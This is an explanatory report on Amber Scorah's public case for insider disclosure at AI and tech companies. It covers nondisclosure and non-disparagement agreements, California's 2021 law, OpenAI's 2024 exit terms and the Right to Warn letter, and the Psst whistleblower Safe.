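# Amber Scorah's Public Arguments for Insider Disclosure at AI Companies

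## Before 2024: Nondisclosure agreements and Scorah's work with whistleblowers

Amber Scorah is a writer who helps people inside powerful organisations make public what they know. Her Tech Policy Press biography, *Amber Scorah*, lists three organisations that she co-founded: Lioness, which publishes whistleblowers' stories; Psst.org, a secure platform for AI and tech workers with something to report; and Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability. Her central claim about AI is that the public depends on insiders to learn what AI companies do, and that contracts, surveillance and fear of punishment keep those insiders quiet. She came to this view from other industries. Her Fortune author page, also titled *Amber Scorah*, lists five opinion pieces that she co-wrote between April 2022 and January 2024, and none of their titles mentions AI. Her early case rests mostly on harassment and discrimination,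 and it is an open question how much of it applies to technical dangers.

Insider disclosure means that someone who works or worked at a company shares information about its conduct with others, such as a lawyer, a regulator, a journalist or the public. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger. The law protects only some such reports. Retaliation is punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or damage to a career.

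A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from revealing specified information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone from criticising a company, even on the basis of public facts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021) that truth is a defence against a claim of defamation but not against a claim of breaking a non-disparagement agreement. The committee quoted a large corporation's standard clause, which forbids any harmful statement, "truthful or otherwise". Some contracts also set the penalty in advance, reportedly at up to a million dollars per violation, though the committee doubted that courts would uphold the harshest penalties.

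Companies can also use pay as a threat. Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units that an employee earns over time. Equity the employee has already earned is called vested equity, and if the company takes it back or blocks its sale, that is called a clawback. Both terms became important in 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreements came to light.

### The playbook

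Scorah's account of how organisations suppress information starts with the Jehovah's Witnesses. In 2019 she published a memoir about leaving the religion, and she lost friends and family as a result. Later, while connecting whistleblowers with journalists, she noticed companies using similar tactics. "There is a sort of playbook that powerful entities seem to use," she told Turk (2025) in *Shared Secrets*, a profile for WIRED. She said that they try to discredit the person who exposes them, and that the person's own community may then reject them.

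This sequence involves no contract. The organisation discredits the person, but colleagues and friends do the shunning, and they may not need to be told. If Scorah is right, abolishing every NDA would still leave much of the pressure in place. Turk also reports that, after the memoir, Scorah heard from many people who had been questioning the religion's practices. Silence had hidden how many people shared these doubts. That experience fits her later interest in the Psst Safe, an encrypted deposit box that can match similar reports and lets people contribute "without having to take it all on their shoulders", as she told the Columbia Journalism Review.

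The comparison is limited because a person who falls out with a closed religion can lose nearly every relationship she has, while an engineer can often find another employer. Scorah also bases the playbook on what she has observed in her own life and her sources' lives. She doesn't say how often it happens or how many people speak up without being harmed.

### "Conscientious objectors"

Scorah and Ariella Steinhorn, her partner at Lioness, wrote about the contracts themselves in *Take a Hard Look at the Nondisclosure Agreement*, an opinion piece for the technology news site The Information. The piece appears to date from 2021, since they refer to June 2020 as "last June" and to a California law of October 2021 as still to come.

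They begin with Ifeoma Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks, two former Pinterest employees. Both believed the company had paid them less than white colleagues. They also said they had faced racist comments, and retaliation when they complained. Both had signed NDAs on leaving, so they risked a lawsuit and their prospects in the industry when they spoke out. Pinterest did not respond to The Information's requests for comment.

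Steinhorn and Scorah count the two women among a growing number of "conscientious objectors" to restrictive NDAs. The phrase, usually used for people who refuse military service, implies that the objector admits to breaking the contract but believes something else outweighs the promise. Steinhorn and Scorah also cite an earlier example from 2017, when former employees of the Weinstein Company, the film company whose head faced many accusations of sexual abuse, declared that they were openly breaking their NDAs. The employees said their boss had already violated his contract with them, which was to provide a safe place to work.

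This is an argument from reciprocity, and it works well when the employer has wronged the person who signed. It is weaker for an employee who was treated fairly but has discovered a danger to strangers. That employee needs a justification based on the public's interest in knowing.

Steinhorn and Scorah also complained that NDAs don't match the values most companies profess, and they thought business leaders could easily correct this. The mismatch mattered in Ozoma's case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, she decided to take the risk when Pinterest publicly expressed support for the Black Lives Matter movement, because she considered the company's support hypocritical.

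It is hard to measure how much NDAs silence people. In *I work with people considering breaking their NDA to tell a story* (2024), Steinhorn cites estimates that between 33% and 57% of US workers are under an NDA or a similar agreement, and adds that these contracts often require signers to keep them secret. In *Why You Should Be Worried About Tech's Love Affair With NDAs* (Roberts, 2019), the law professor Orly Lobel says that technology firms began using NDAs in the 1970s to protect trade secrets. By 2019, companies such as Google, Apple and Amazon expected every low-level employee and contractor to sign one. Legal experts thought judges would refuse to enforce many of the broadest NDAs, but hardly anyone had tested them in court, and companies risked no penalty for asking people to sign them.

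Ozoma says people fear the legal process more than the verdict. In an interview quoted in the Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*, she lists having to hire a lawyer, take days off work for depositions and find a babysitter. The same page cites a 2020 poll on Blind, an anonymous message board, in which nearly 40% of tech workers who reported signing NDAs felt that the agreement limited what they could discuss. The poll covered only Blind users.

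### Lioness and the Blue Origin essay

Steinhorn and Scorah started Lioness in 2019. Steinhorn had begun her career in corporate public relations. She told American University's *Never Cease, Never Desist* that she saw there "what narrative could do for powerful people". Lioness offered workers the same service. It checked a source's account, arranged for a lawyer to look at any NDA, found a reporter and explained how interviews work. It didn't charge sources, and covered the cost with paid publicity work for nonprofits and companies. Lioness also published first-person essays itself, after fact-checking and legal review.

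Its best-known essay appeared on September 30, 2021. In *Bezos Wants to Create a Better Future in Space*, 21 current and former employees of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, described the firm as sexist, careless about the environment and hard on its workers' mental health. Only Alexandra Abrams, the former head of employee communications, gave her name, but reporters at Fortune (2021) saw the full list. On safety, the signatories wrote that the company often put speed and cost-cutting ahead of the resources that quality required, and that managers shut down concerns about flying New Shepard, the rocket that had carried Bezos to space that July.

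They also wrote that in 2019 the company's leaders had asked all employees to sign a non-disparagement clause binding them "and their heirs" never to hurt the company's goodwill. The forum post *21 Employees of Blue Origin Sign Open Letter Alleging Sexism* reproduces this passage. Blue Origin replied to the essay that it had no tolerance for discrimination or harassment and ran a 24-hour anonymous hotline.

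Abrams had broken an NDA that she signed in return for severance pay. According to Steinhorn, Blue Origin sent a letter demanding the money back, nearly $50,000, but never followed up. Steinhorn presumes that the company feared publicity. She says that suing over an NDA creates a public court record, which draws attention to what the company wants to hide. But she also mentions Juliana Goddard, whom Kanye West's company Yeezy did sue. Abrams's case is also a poor guide to what usually happens, because we don't hear about the people whom a demand letter frightened into silence.

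A week after the essay, Ozoma launched the Tech Worker Handbook, a free website she created for workers considering speaking out, as Axios reported in *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers* (2021). Lioness contributed the handbook's guide to dealing with the media. The guide, *Media*, names Steinhorn and Scorah as the people behind Lioness and is the closest thing to a record of Scorah's advice to tech workers at the time. It cautions that whistleblowers may become public figures "whether they like it or not" and that early mistakes can seriously harm them. It also advises them to bring evidence, because news publishers are accountable for what they assert as fact in a way that social media platforms mostly are not. Ozoma is similarly cautious in *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, writing that the site is not a "call to action to whistleblow".

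### What California changed

The day after the handbook's launch, the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021). Two 2018 laws already restricted nondisclosure agreements. One barred settlements from concealing the facts of sexual harassment and sex discrimination once someone had filed a claim. The other barred employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts in exchange for a job, a raise or a bonus, but it did not cover severance agreements. The Senate committee thought the settlement law would have covered Ozoma if her complaint had concerned only sex discrimination, but it also concerned race.

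The new law extended the rule on settlements to every kind of workplace harassment and discrimination, for agreements made from 2022. It also barred employers from using severance agreements to prohibit workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Non-disparagement clauses about working conditions now had to state the right to disclose such acts, and employers had to give departing workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer. "Unlawful" covers any conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal, so the protection extends beyond harassment.

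Employers may still protect trade secrets and any confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts, and they may keep the size of a severance payment secret. The committee gave the example of a restaurant, which can make its staff promise not to badmouth burgers that merely taste bad but cannot stop them from revealing that the meat is spoiled, because serving spoiled meat breaks the health code. The test is whether the conduct is lawful, so an agreement can still stop employees from disclosing confidential information about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

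### The case for confidentiality

Thirteen business groups, led by the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They argued that employers do not have to offer severance pay, and do so in exchange for a promise not to sue and protection for their intellectual property and reputation. The groups said employers would pay less or nothing if they could no longer require silence in return, and that people who had just lost their jobs would bear the loss. The committee accepted that severance deals might become somewhat less valuable to employers, but thought the difference debatable, because most employees could not pay much in damages and a company that sues an employee looks bad.

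Another argument, which the Financial Times set out in *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021), rests on freedom of contract: an employee who settles a dispute trades the right to speak for money, and both sides may prefer the bargain. But some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the negotiation, such as the next employee to work for the same manager. Steinhorn herself grants that NDAs "exist for a reason" and that some information should stay private.

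Trade secrets are the strongest reason for confidentiality, and reforms like California's barely affect their protection. Hrdy and Seaman found in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* that confidentiality agreements almost always cover more than trade secrets. A law review note, *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), argues that courts could enforce such agreements more narrowly without endangering the most valuable business information, because other areas of law already largely protect it.

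### From harassment to technical safety

Scorah had begun to write about technical risk before she turned to AI. In 2023 she, Steinhorn and Chelsey Glasson, a former Google researcher who had sued the company over her treatment during pregnancy, published *Companies are spending big money to cover up bullying and discrimination*. They imagine an engineer at a car manufacturer who finds a dangerous defect. The company calculates that it is cheaper to pay the engineer to leave quietly, and then spends hundreds of millions of dollars on recalls and lawsuits. They write that the same logic applies to vaccine developers and energy companies.

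The example is invented, and the company in it loses money only because the defect becomes known, which hush money is meant to prevent. The remedy also doesn't fit the engineer's case well. The three authors wanted companies to tell shareholders how they handle employee complaints, but most of the figures they proposed concern harassment and discrimination. Only their suggestion of anonymised results from whistleblower hotlines would plausibly have included a warning about a production line.

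The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the safety allegations in the Blue Origin essay and closed the matter in December 2021 after finding "no specific safety issues" (Shepardson, 2021). This is limited evidence against the signatories, because the investigators had not spoken to any of the engineers who signed anonymously and had no power to ask Blue Origin for documents or interviews. Wattles reported these limits in *FAA says lack of federal whistleblower protections is 'enormous factor'*, using investigators' emails she obtained for CNN Business. No federal statute protected commercial space workers from retaliation, and the investigators believed that this had done much to stop them from going further. One engineer had planned to send an anonymous statement but backed out for fear that someone would trace it.

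So the review provides little evidence about whether the rockets were safe. A New Shepard rocket did fail in September 2022. The FAA (2023) traced the accident to an engine nozzle that had run too hot and required 21 corrective actions, including organisational changes. That is suggestive at most, since a nozzle failure a year later does not confirm what the signatories wrote about the company's priorities.

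The emails support one of Scorah's points, that fear of retaliation keeps engineers quiet about safety as well as harassment. Other parts of her early argument apply less easily to safety concerns. Someone harassed by an executive can testify to it, and readers can weigh the account without special knowledge. But an engineer's worry about a rocket is partly a forecast, and outsiders need documents and other engineers to check it, neither of which the FAA had.

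A rule like California's protects people who disclose harassment because harassment is illegal, but much technical risk breaks no law. Wattles quotes the Congressional Research Service as saying that, in most cases, the FAA could not regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. An engineer might have thought a launch reckless without being able to name a rule it violated, and under California's test an employer could have required that engineer to stay silent.

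Secrecy is also easier to defend when the danger is technical. A company has no legitimate commercial reason to hide harassment, but it does have one to hide safety test results for an unreleased AI model, because competitors would want them. Outsiders would need the same results to judge the risk. Even if a reform freed an engineer from an NDA, the engineer could still face a trade secret claim for taking those results to the press.

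## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and the founding of Psst

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company. She later obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents that show step by step how OpenAI pressured employees who were leaving.

### How the exit terms worked

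OpenAI paid people partly in units that work much like shares. The pressure began with the paperwork for new staff, which required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past disputes, so a new employee had little reason to worry about it.

The document that departing employees received went much further. In two cases that Vox reviewed, it expired after seven days. California's 2021 law guarantees five business days to consult a lawyer, which is roughly the same length of time, so the deadline may have been legal. But it was very short for a decision that could cost someone millions of dollars.

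*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong forum post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, reproduces the main clauses. Employees promised not to disparage OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date. They also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", so they could not tell anyone they had signed it. Employees who broke these promises were liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

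Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested units or the ability to sell them. Losing the ability to sell was nearly as serious as losing the units, because staff could sell only on the occasional dates that OpenAI arranged. Employees had already earned this equity as pay, so the business groups' argument that silence is a fair exchange for severance pay doesn't fit these terms.

Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could also easily mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Their list was incomplete, and they had confirmed few of the cases, but some of the people on it had gone on to evaluate AI systems or advise governments.

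It is less clear how much the agreement prohibited. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Scholl and his co-author had read one clause too broadly, and that it only barred people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships. Beth Barnes, who had signed and now runs research at the AI evaluator METR, had assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable criticism. Lawyers later told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. But signers couldn't easily compare interpretations with former colleagues, because the agreement forbade them to discuss it.

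### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His posts about leaving did not mention the exit agreement. It came up in May, when a LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested that funders compensate him for refusing to sign it and asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI insiders, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

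He explained that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. He could call OpenAI reckless, but he could not support the claim with confidential information from his time there.

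Barnes made the same point about AI companies in general. She wrote that confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on what someone saw at work, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. If she is right, the non-disparagement clause that caused the scandal mattered less than the confidentiality agreement.

AIWI quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that everyone signed the exit agreement until Kokotajlo refused. That is an exaggeration, since several other former employees have said they never signed it or never received it. Kokotajlo's refusal became important because he discussed it publicly and said what he might lose.

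He seems to have kept the equity in the end. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's first report on May 17. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI has since maintained that it never cancelled anyone's, whether or not they signed.

### The apology and the releases

Altman apologised in the same post, writing that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Days later Piper published documents showing that senior executives, including Altman, had signed off on the terms that threatened people's equity. Gizmodo took this as a sign that he did know. His signature makes his denial harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

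On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and to release former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused.

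At first, only five people said publicly that OpenAI had released them. One former employee explained in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* why others might be holding back. The release email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so this person had to ask human resources for permission to mention the release. Some emails said only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal effect of an email was uncertain.

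William Saunders, a former safety researcher who had signed, was still worried in June. He told TIME that he might lose access to "vested equity worth millions of dollars" by giving the interview.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, had similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. When people began discussing the terms publicly in July, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since June 1. He said that people who had signed were free to say so and that the company would not enforce the terms. AIWI mentions no threat to vested equity in Anthropic's case. Both companies changed their terms voluntarily, and the law still allowed any other AI company to propose restrictions as broad as OpenAI's.

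### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024 anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. They followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair on July 1. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up the financial awards the government pays to some whistleblowers. It was unclear whether the agreements were still in effect.

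Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in public, which a company can often restrict by contract. The complaint instead concerned reports to the government, which federal law already protected. On July 13 the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto called the contracts illegal in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

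The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman, worried that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). Five other senators also wrote to Altman. AIWI, writing in 2026, knew of no publicly disclosed action by the SEC, so the allegations are still unproven. Even a ruling against OpenAI would have helped people who wanted to go to regulators much more than those who wanted to speak to a journalist.

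### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, before the complaint became public, 13 current and former AI company employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton. The other six were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

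The signatories point out that AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, such as what the systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to tell governments about this and none to tell the public, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower protection doesn't help much, because it covers illegal activity and many of the risks "are not yet regulated". California's law had also failed to protect the engineer who thinks a rocket launch is reckless but legal.

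They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no punishing such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. An anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
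4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, but the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and a company and a worried employee could easily disagree.

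OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. But Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at the company, argued that safety work depends on trusting colleagues to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His worry is partly justified, because people who expect a leak may stop writing down their doubts, leaving less for anyone to act on. TIME answered that his argument depends in part on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events had called into question.

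Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) raised a different objection, that the signatories offered very few specifics. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo made only one concrete complaint, that Microsoft was thought by some staff to have put an updated GPT-4 into Bing search without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged the obvious reply, that confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from saying more, which was their complaint.

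The reply is reasonable, but it can't show that there was anything serious to reveal. A group with alarming evidence and a group with only general unease would both have had to write a vague letter. The reply also doesn't answer Platformer's further complaint that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice, which nobody needs confidential information to describe. On the same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence and its dangers. His paper shows that a former employee could argue at length in public, though it was mostly about the future and did not settle what OpenAI had done wrong.

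### Scorah's earlier argument and the OpenAI case

Scorah appears to have said little or nothing in public about these events at the time. She was running another organisation she had founded, and Parallel Story's *A narrative movement challenging the status quo* describes her work there with whistleblowers from companies including Twitter, Uber and Apple. Her earlier writing on NDAs applies to the OpenAI case in several ways.

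Saunders is close to the "conscientious objectors" whom Scorah and Steinhorn had praised in The Information, since he signed an agreement and then spoke anyway. Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he had no such promise to break. Scorah and Steinhorn's argument from reciprocity works against OpenAI's exit terms, which threatened the signers' own pay. But most of the risks the Right to Warn letter describes would fall on strangers, so its signatories relied instead on the public's need for information, which is closer to the argument Scorah now makes about AI.

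Barnes's comments also support the part of Scorah's "playbook" that doesn't rely on contracts. Describing her own experience, Barnes wrote that AI companies have informal ways to discourage criticism, such as being less keen to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. She added that many researchers stay silent because they would rather be neutral experts than campaigners, a reason Scorah's account leaves out.

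Steinhorn published her Fortune essay on people who break NDAs on July 1, the date of the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC. She wrote it alone and did not mention OpenAI. She cited researchers' estimates of how many US workers are under NDAs, but these include ordinary confidentiality agreements, so they don't show how many people face terms like OpenAI's. She expected more people to break their NDAs as new rules reduced the risk, and noted that the SEC was examining non-disparagement clauses more closely. Most of her examples were people who wanted to talk about how an employer had treated them or their colleagues.

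### The founding of Psst

Scorah co-founded Psst in September 2024 with Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer, and Rebecca Petras, a former journalist. Gibson and Petras had both worked at the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. In a funding appeal, Psst reported a $400,000 grant from the Silicon Valley Community Fund and $16,000 from individuals. It planned to start with workers at large technology and AI companies and people whose work connects technology with government.

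The founders gave somewhat different reasons for starting Psst. Gibson had seen important information fail to reach the public because it was scattered. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025), she described three whistleblowers at Meta who knew about the company's moderation of posts during the war in Gaza. Each had part of the story, but they worked separately with different journalists or, in one case, a civil society group, and the story never came out. Petras argued that a handful of whistleblowers could never supply enough information to hold companies accountable, and that the traditional way of supporting them did nothing to increase the supply.

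In January 2025, Gibson also told TIME about the "first mover problem", in which several people may share a concern but none wants to risk speaking first. Scorah gave a more practical explanation, saying that many whistleblowers make mistakes because they "didn't realize they were whistleblowers until it was much too late", and she wanted Psst to guide them earlier.

None of the three cited the OpenAI affair as a reason for founding Psst, and they described a slightly different problem. The Meta whistleblowers were willing to talk but did not know about each other, while OpenAI's former staff had signed contracts that forbade them to speak. The problems overlap because the secrecy clause in OpenAI's agreement also kept those who signed it from finding out how many others had doubts about it.

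## 2025: The case for disclosing as a group

Psst opened the Safe to tech workers and government employees on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. "We're probably going to be quite busy in the next four years," Scorah told CJR. The founders' separate reasons for starting Psst fit together into one argument for the Safe:

1. Companies split up information, so each worker sees only part of a story (Gibson).
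2. The first-mover problem keeps people waiting for each other (Gibson).
3. Many whistleblowers get advice too late to avoid mistakes (Scorah).
4. A handful of whistleblowers is not enough (Petras).
5. Therefore a trusted third party should collect the pieces, connect the people who hold them and give them legal advice before anyone goes public.

Gibson's best evidence for the split is the three Meta sources whose story never came out. She has since said that the people who approach her have "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle". In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, she blames the industry's reaction to Frances Haugen's leak of internal Facebook documents. She thinks it led companies to restrict access to information and watch their staff more closely. This is one lawyer's impression of her own clients, and someone who holds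 a complete story may go straight to a reporter instead.

Two whistleblowers give some support to the idea that people wait for each other to speak up. Mark MacGann, who disclosed more than 100,000 records from Uber, admits that he held back for months hoping a colleague would go first. Ed Pierson, who raised the alarm about Boeing's 737 MAX, believes that contact with other employees might have revealed a fuller picture earlier and "potentially saved lives". Both men sit on Psst's board. Both also eventually spoke up, so their experience is evidence of delay rather than permanent silence. People who never speak up are harder to find and interview.

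Scorah's point about early mistakes is easier to check. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a page on the open-source tip line that the Safe uses, warns people not to use work devices or take confidential information before talking to a lawyer. It adds that going to journalists first can forfeit legal protection in the United States. A worried employee could easily make all of these mistakes in one evening. But a lawyer can prevent them without matching the employee with anyone else, so Scorah's point supports early legal advice more than collective disclosure.

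### What happens to people who speak

Waiting for someone else to speak first makes sense only if the first person to speak suffers for it. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that Meta fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists. Meta also used a non-disparagement agreement to get an emergency arbitrator to ban Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, according to *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. Meta's staff sent reporters negative statements about her in advance, which resembles the "playbook" Scorah described to WIRED. The company said the book mixed old claims with "false accusations about our executives". *'Careless People' author accuses Meta of 'punishing' whistleblower*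 (Cooper, 2026) reports that Wynn-Williams has since sued Meta and says it is making an example of her to deter others.

Many of the industry's recent dismissals followed protests, so they are weaker evidence about disclosure, but they are relevant to whether acting as a group protects workers. In 2024, Google fired more than 50 workers who it said had taken part in protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A spokesperson said they had occupied workspaces and made colleagues feel unsafe. These workers acted as a large group and still lost their jobs. Gibson told TIME that whistleblowers who come forward together tend to fare better, because the company "can't go after one individual" if it doesn't know who the source was. By that reasoning, the protection comes mainly from anonymity, so a group is much less protected if the company can identify its members.

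The evidence on other harms is thinner. Jones cites Dutch research in which most whistleblowers suffered severe anxiety, depression or other mental health problems, but she doesn't describe how the researchers chose their subjects, and people whose disclosures went badly may be easier to find. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* lists financial ruin, the loss of family and friends, and employers publishing whistleblowers' private details, but gives no numbers. Psst features in a Washington Post report on former tech workers headlined "Tech whistleblowers face million-dollar debts, job loss and isolation".

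None of this shows how often leakers face retaliation, because those who leak without consequences stay hidden and can't be counted. But the few frightening cases that are public can keep other workers from speaking, even if most leakers come to no harm.

### How the Safe works

The Safe is a form of information escrow, in which a third party holds a report and acts on it only when an agreed condition is met. Here the condition is usually a second, similar report. In an invented example, Ana and Ben work at the same AI company but have never met. Ana tests models and notices that a failed safety test is missing from the final report. Ben works in policy, and before that report was finished, his manager told him to assure a regulator that the model had passed. Each event might have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the company misled a regulator.

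When Ana opens the site, Psst first asks whether she is using a work device or network. If she is, it tells her to leave, clear her browser's stored data and come back on a personal device with no employer software on it. She then describes her concern and chooses what should happen to it:

- Psst's lawyers read it at once and advise her.
- It stays encrypted unless it matches another deposit.
- She stores it privately with a date stamp, in case she wants to act later.

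The private option did not yet work when GIJN tested the Safe in its first year, though Psst's login page now lists it. By choosing either of the other options, Ana confirms that she is seeking legal advice. Psst relies on this confirmation to bring her deposit under legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential.

Suppose Ana and Ben both choose to wait for a match. They can tag their deposits with the company, the department and the type of concern, and Psst's legal team compares the tags by hand. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts them to check and then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is or what the other wrote. According to Psst's login page, Ana agrees to decryption in advance, when she accepts the matching process, but according to its main website, depositors choose decryption after the match.

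Psst puts Ana and Ben in touch only if both consent, and they can still decide to do nothing. If they want to go public, the work moves into Scorah's area of expertise. AIWI's directory entry *Psst* lists her as the director of storytelling. She told CJR that Psst approaches a journalist once a story is "a little bit farther along than just another tip in the wild". Psst looks for a journalist who specialises in the subject, or connects the sources with a reporter who is already investigating.

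Gibson says the Safe loosely follows the Callisto Vault, an encrypted tool that helps college students report sexual assault. Callisto matches reports that identify the same perpetrator. Matching suits its purpose well because two reports that name the same man are clearly about the same person, and each student's account supports the other's.

A problem at an AI company has no such identifier. If Ana tags her concern as safety testing and Ben tags his as misleading the government, a search by type of concern would miss the connection. A search could also match two reports that add little to each other, such as when two engineers report the same rumour from the same meeting. Somebody has to judge whether matching reports corroborate each other, which is a good reason to have a lawyer read both.

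### The first year

Gibson told GIJN that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions to the Safe from 55 employees. The matching system had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled an anonymous colleague's, though she couldn't give details. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority wanted to remain anonymous.

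That is a respectable number of people for a new organisation with five employees to help, but it is very little evidence for matching. Gibson said that Psst needed to make the feature better known, and she hoped for a couple of hundred requests and more use of matching by the end of the second year. No later count appears to be public. Psst (2026) announced in February that Gibson had become executive director but gave no figures for the Safe.

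Low awareness is a plausible explanation, because matching works badly until many people use it. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each independently has a probability *p* of depositing a report. A match needs at least two of them, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹. The chance of a match is about 9% if *p* is 5%, and about 62% if *p* is 20%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that everyone chooses matching and picks compatible tags, but they show why 55 depositors spread across the tech industry and government might produce only one match even if the idea is sound.

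But another explanation is less favourable to Psst. People who go looking for a whistleblower organisation may already have decided to act and want advice. The hesitant workers whom the first-mover problem describes may never visit the site. Psst's figures are consistent with both explanations. It would help to know how many depositors chose to wait for a match and how long they have been waiting.

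Psst could reach Gibson's target without its matching having drawn in anyone new, because requests for help may be rising across the field. The Signals Network, Gibson and Petras's former employer, reports in *This is a wake up call* (2026) that 220 people asked it for help in the first three months of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Its *Awareness & More People Speaking Up* mentions similar trends at partner organisations.

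### The Microsoft and WhatsApp cases

Psst's *Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI* credits the organisation with helping Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, expose the company's AI contracts with oil producers. Karen Hao's September 2024 article in The Atlantic described how Microsoft marketed AI to oil companies as a way to extract more fuel while presenting the same technology as good for the climate. Many of the documents Hao saw had also gone to the SEC as part of a complaint that Microsoft had left these climate harms out of its public disclosures.

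Microsoft argued that its AI could help oil companies raise production and cut emissions at the same time, Futurism reports. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also argued that ending this work would help nobody. "It's not as if you can stop producing oil tomorrow," he said, as quoted in reddmonitor's *Microsoft won't save the planet*.

The Safe opened four months after the story, so the employees couldn't have used its matching to find each other, and they didn't need to. Alpine had co-founded an employee sustainability group with nearly 10,000 members, and in 2021 she and her colleague Will Alpine sent Microsoft's leaders an eight-page memo about the oil contracts. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that she went public after pressing the issue internally for years.

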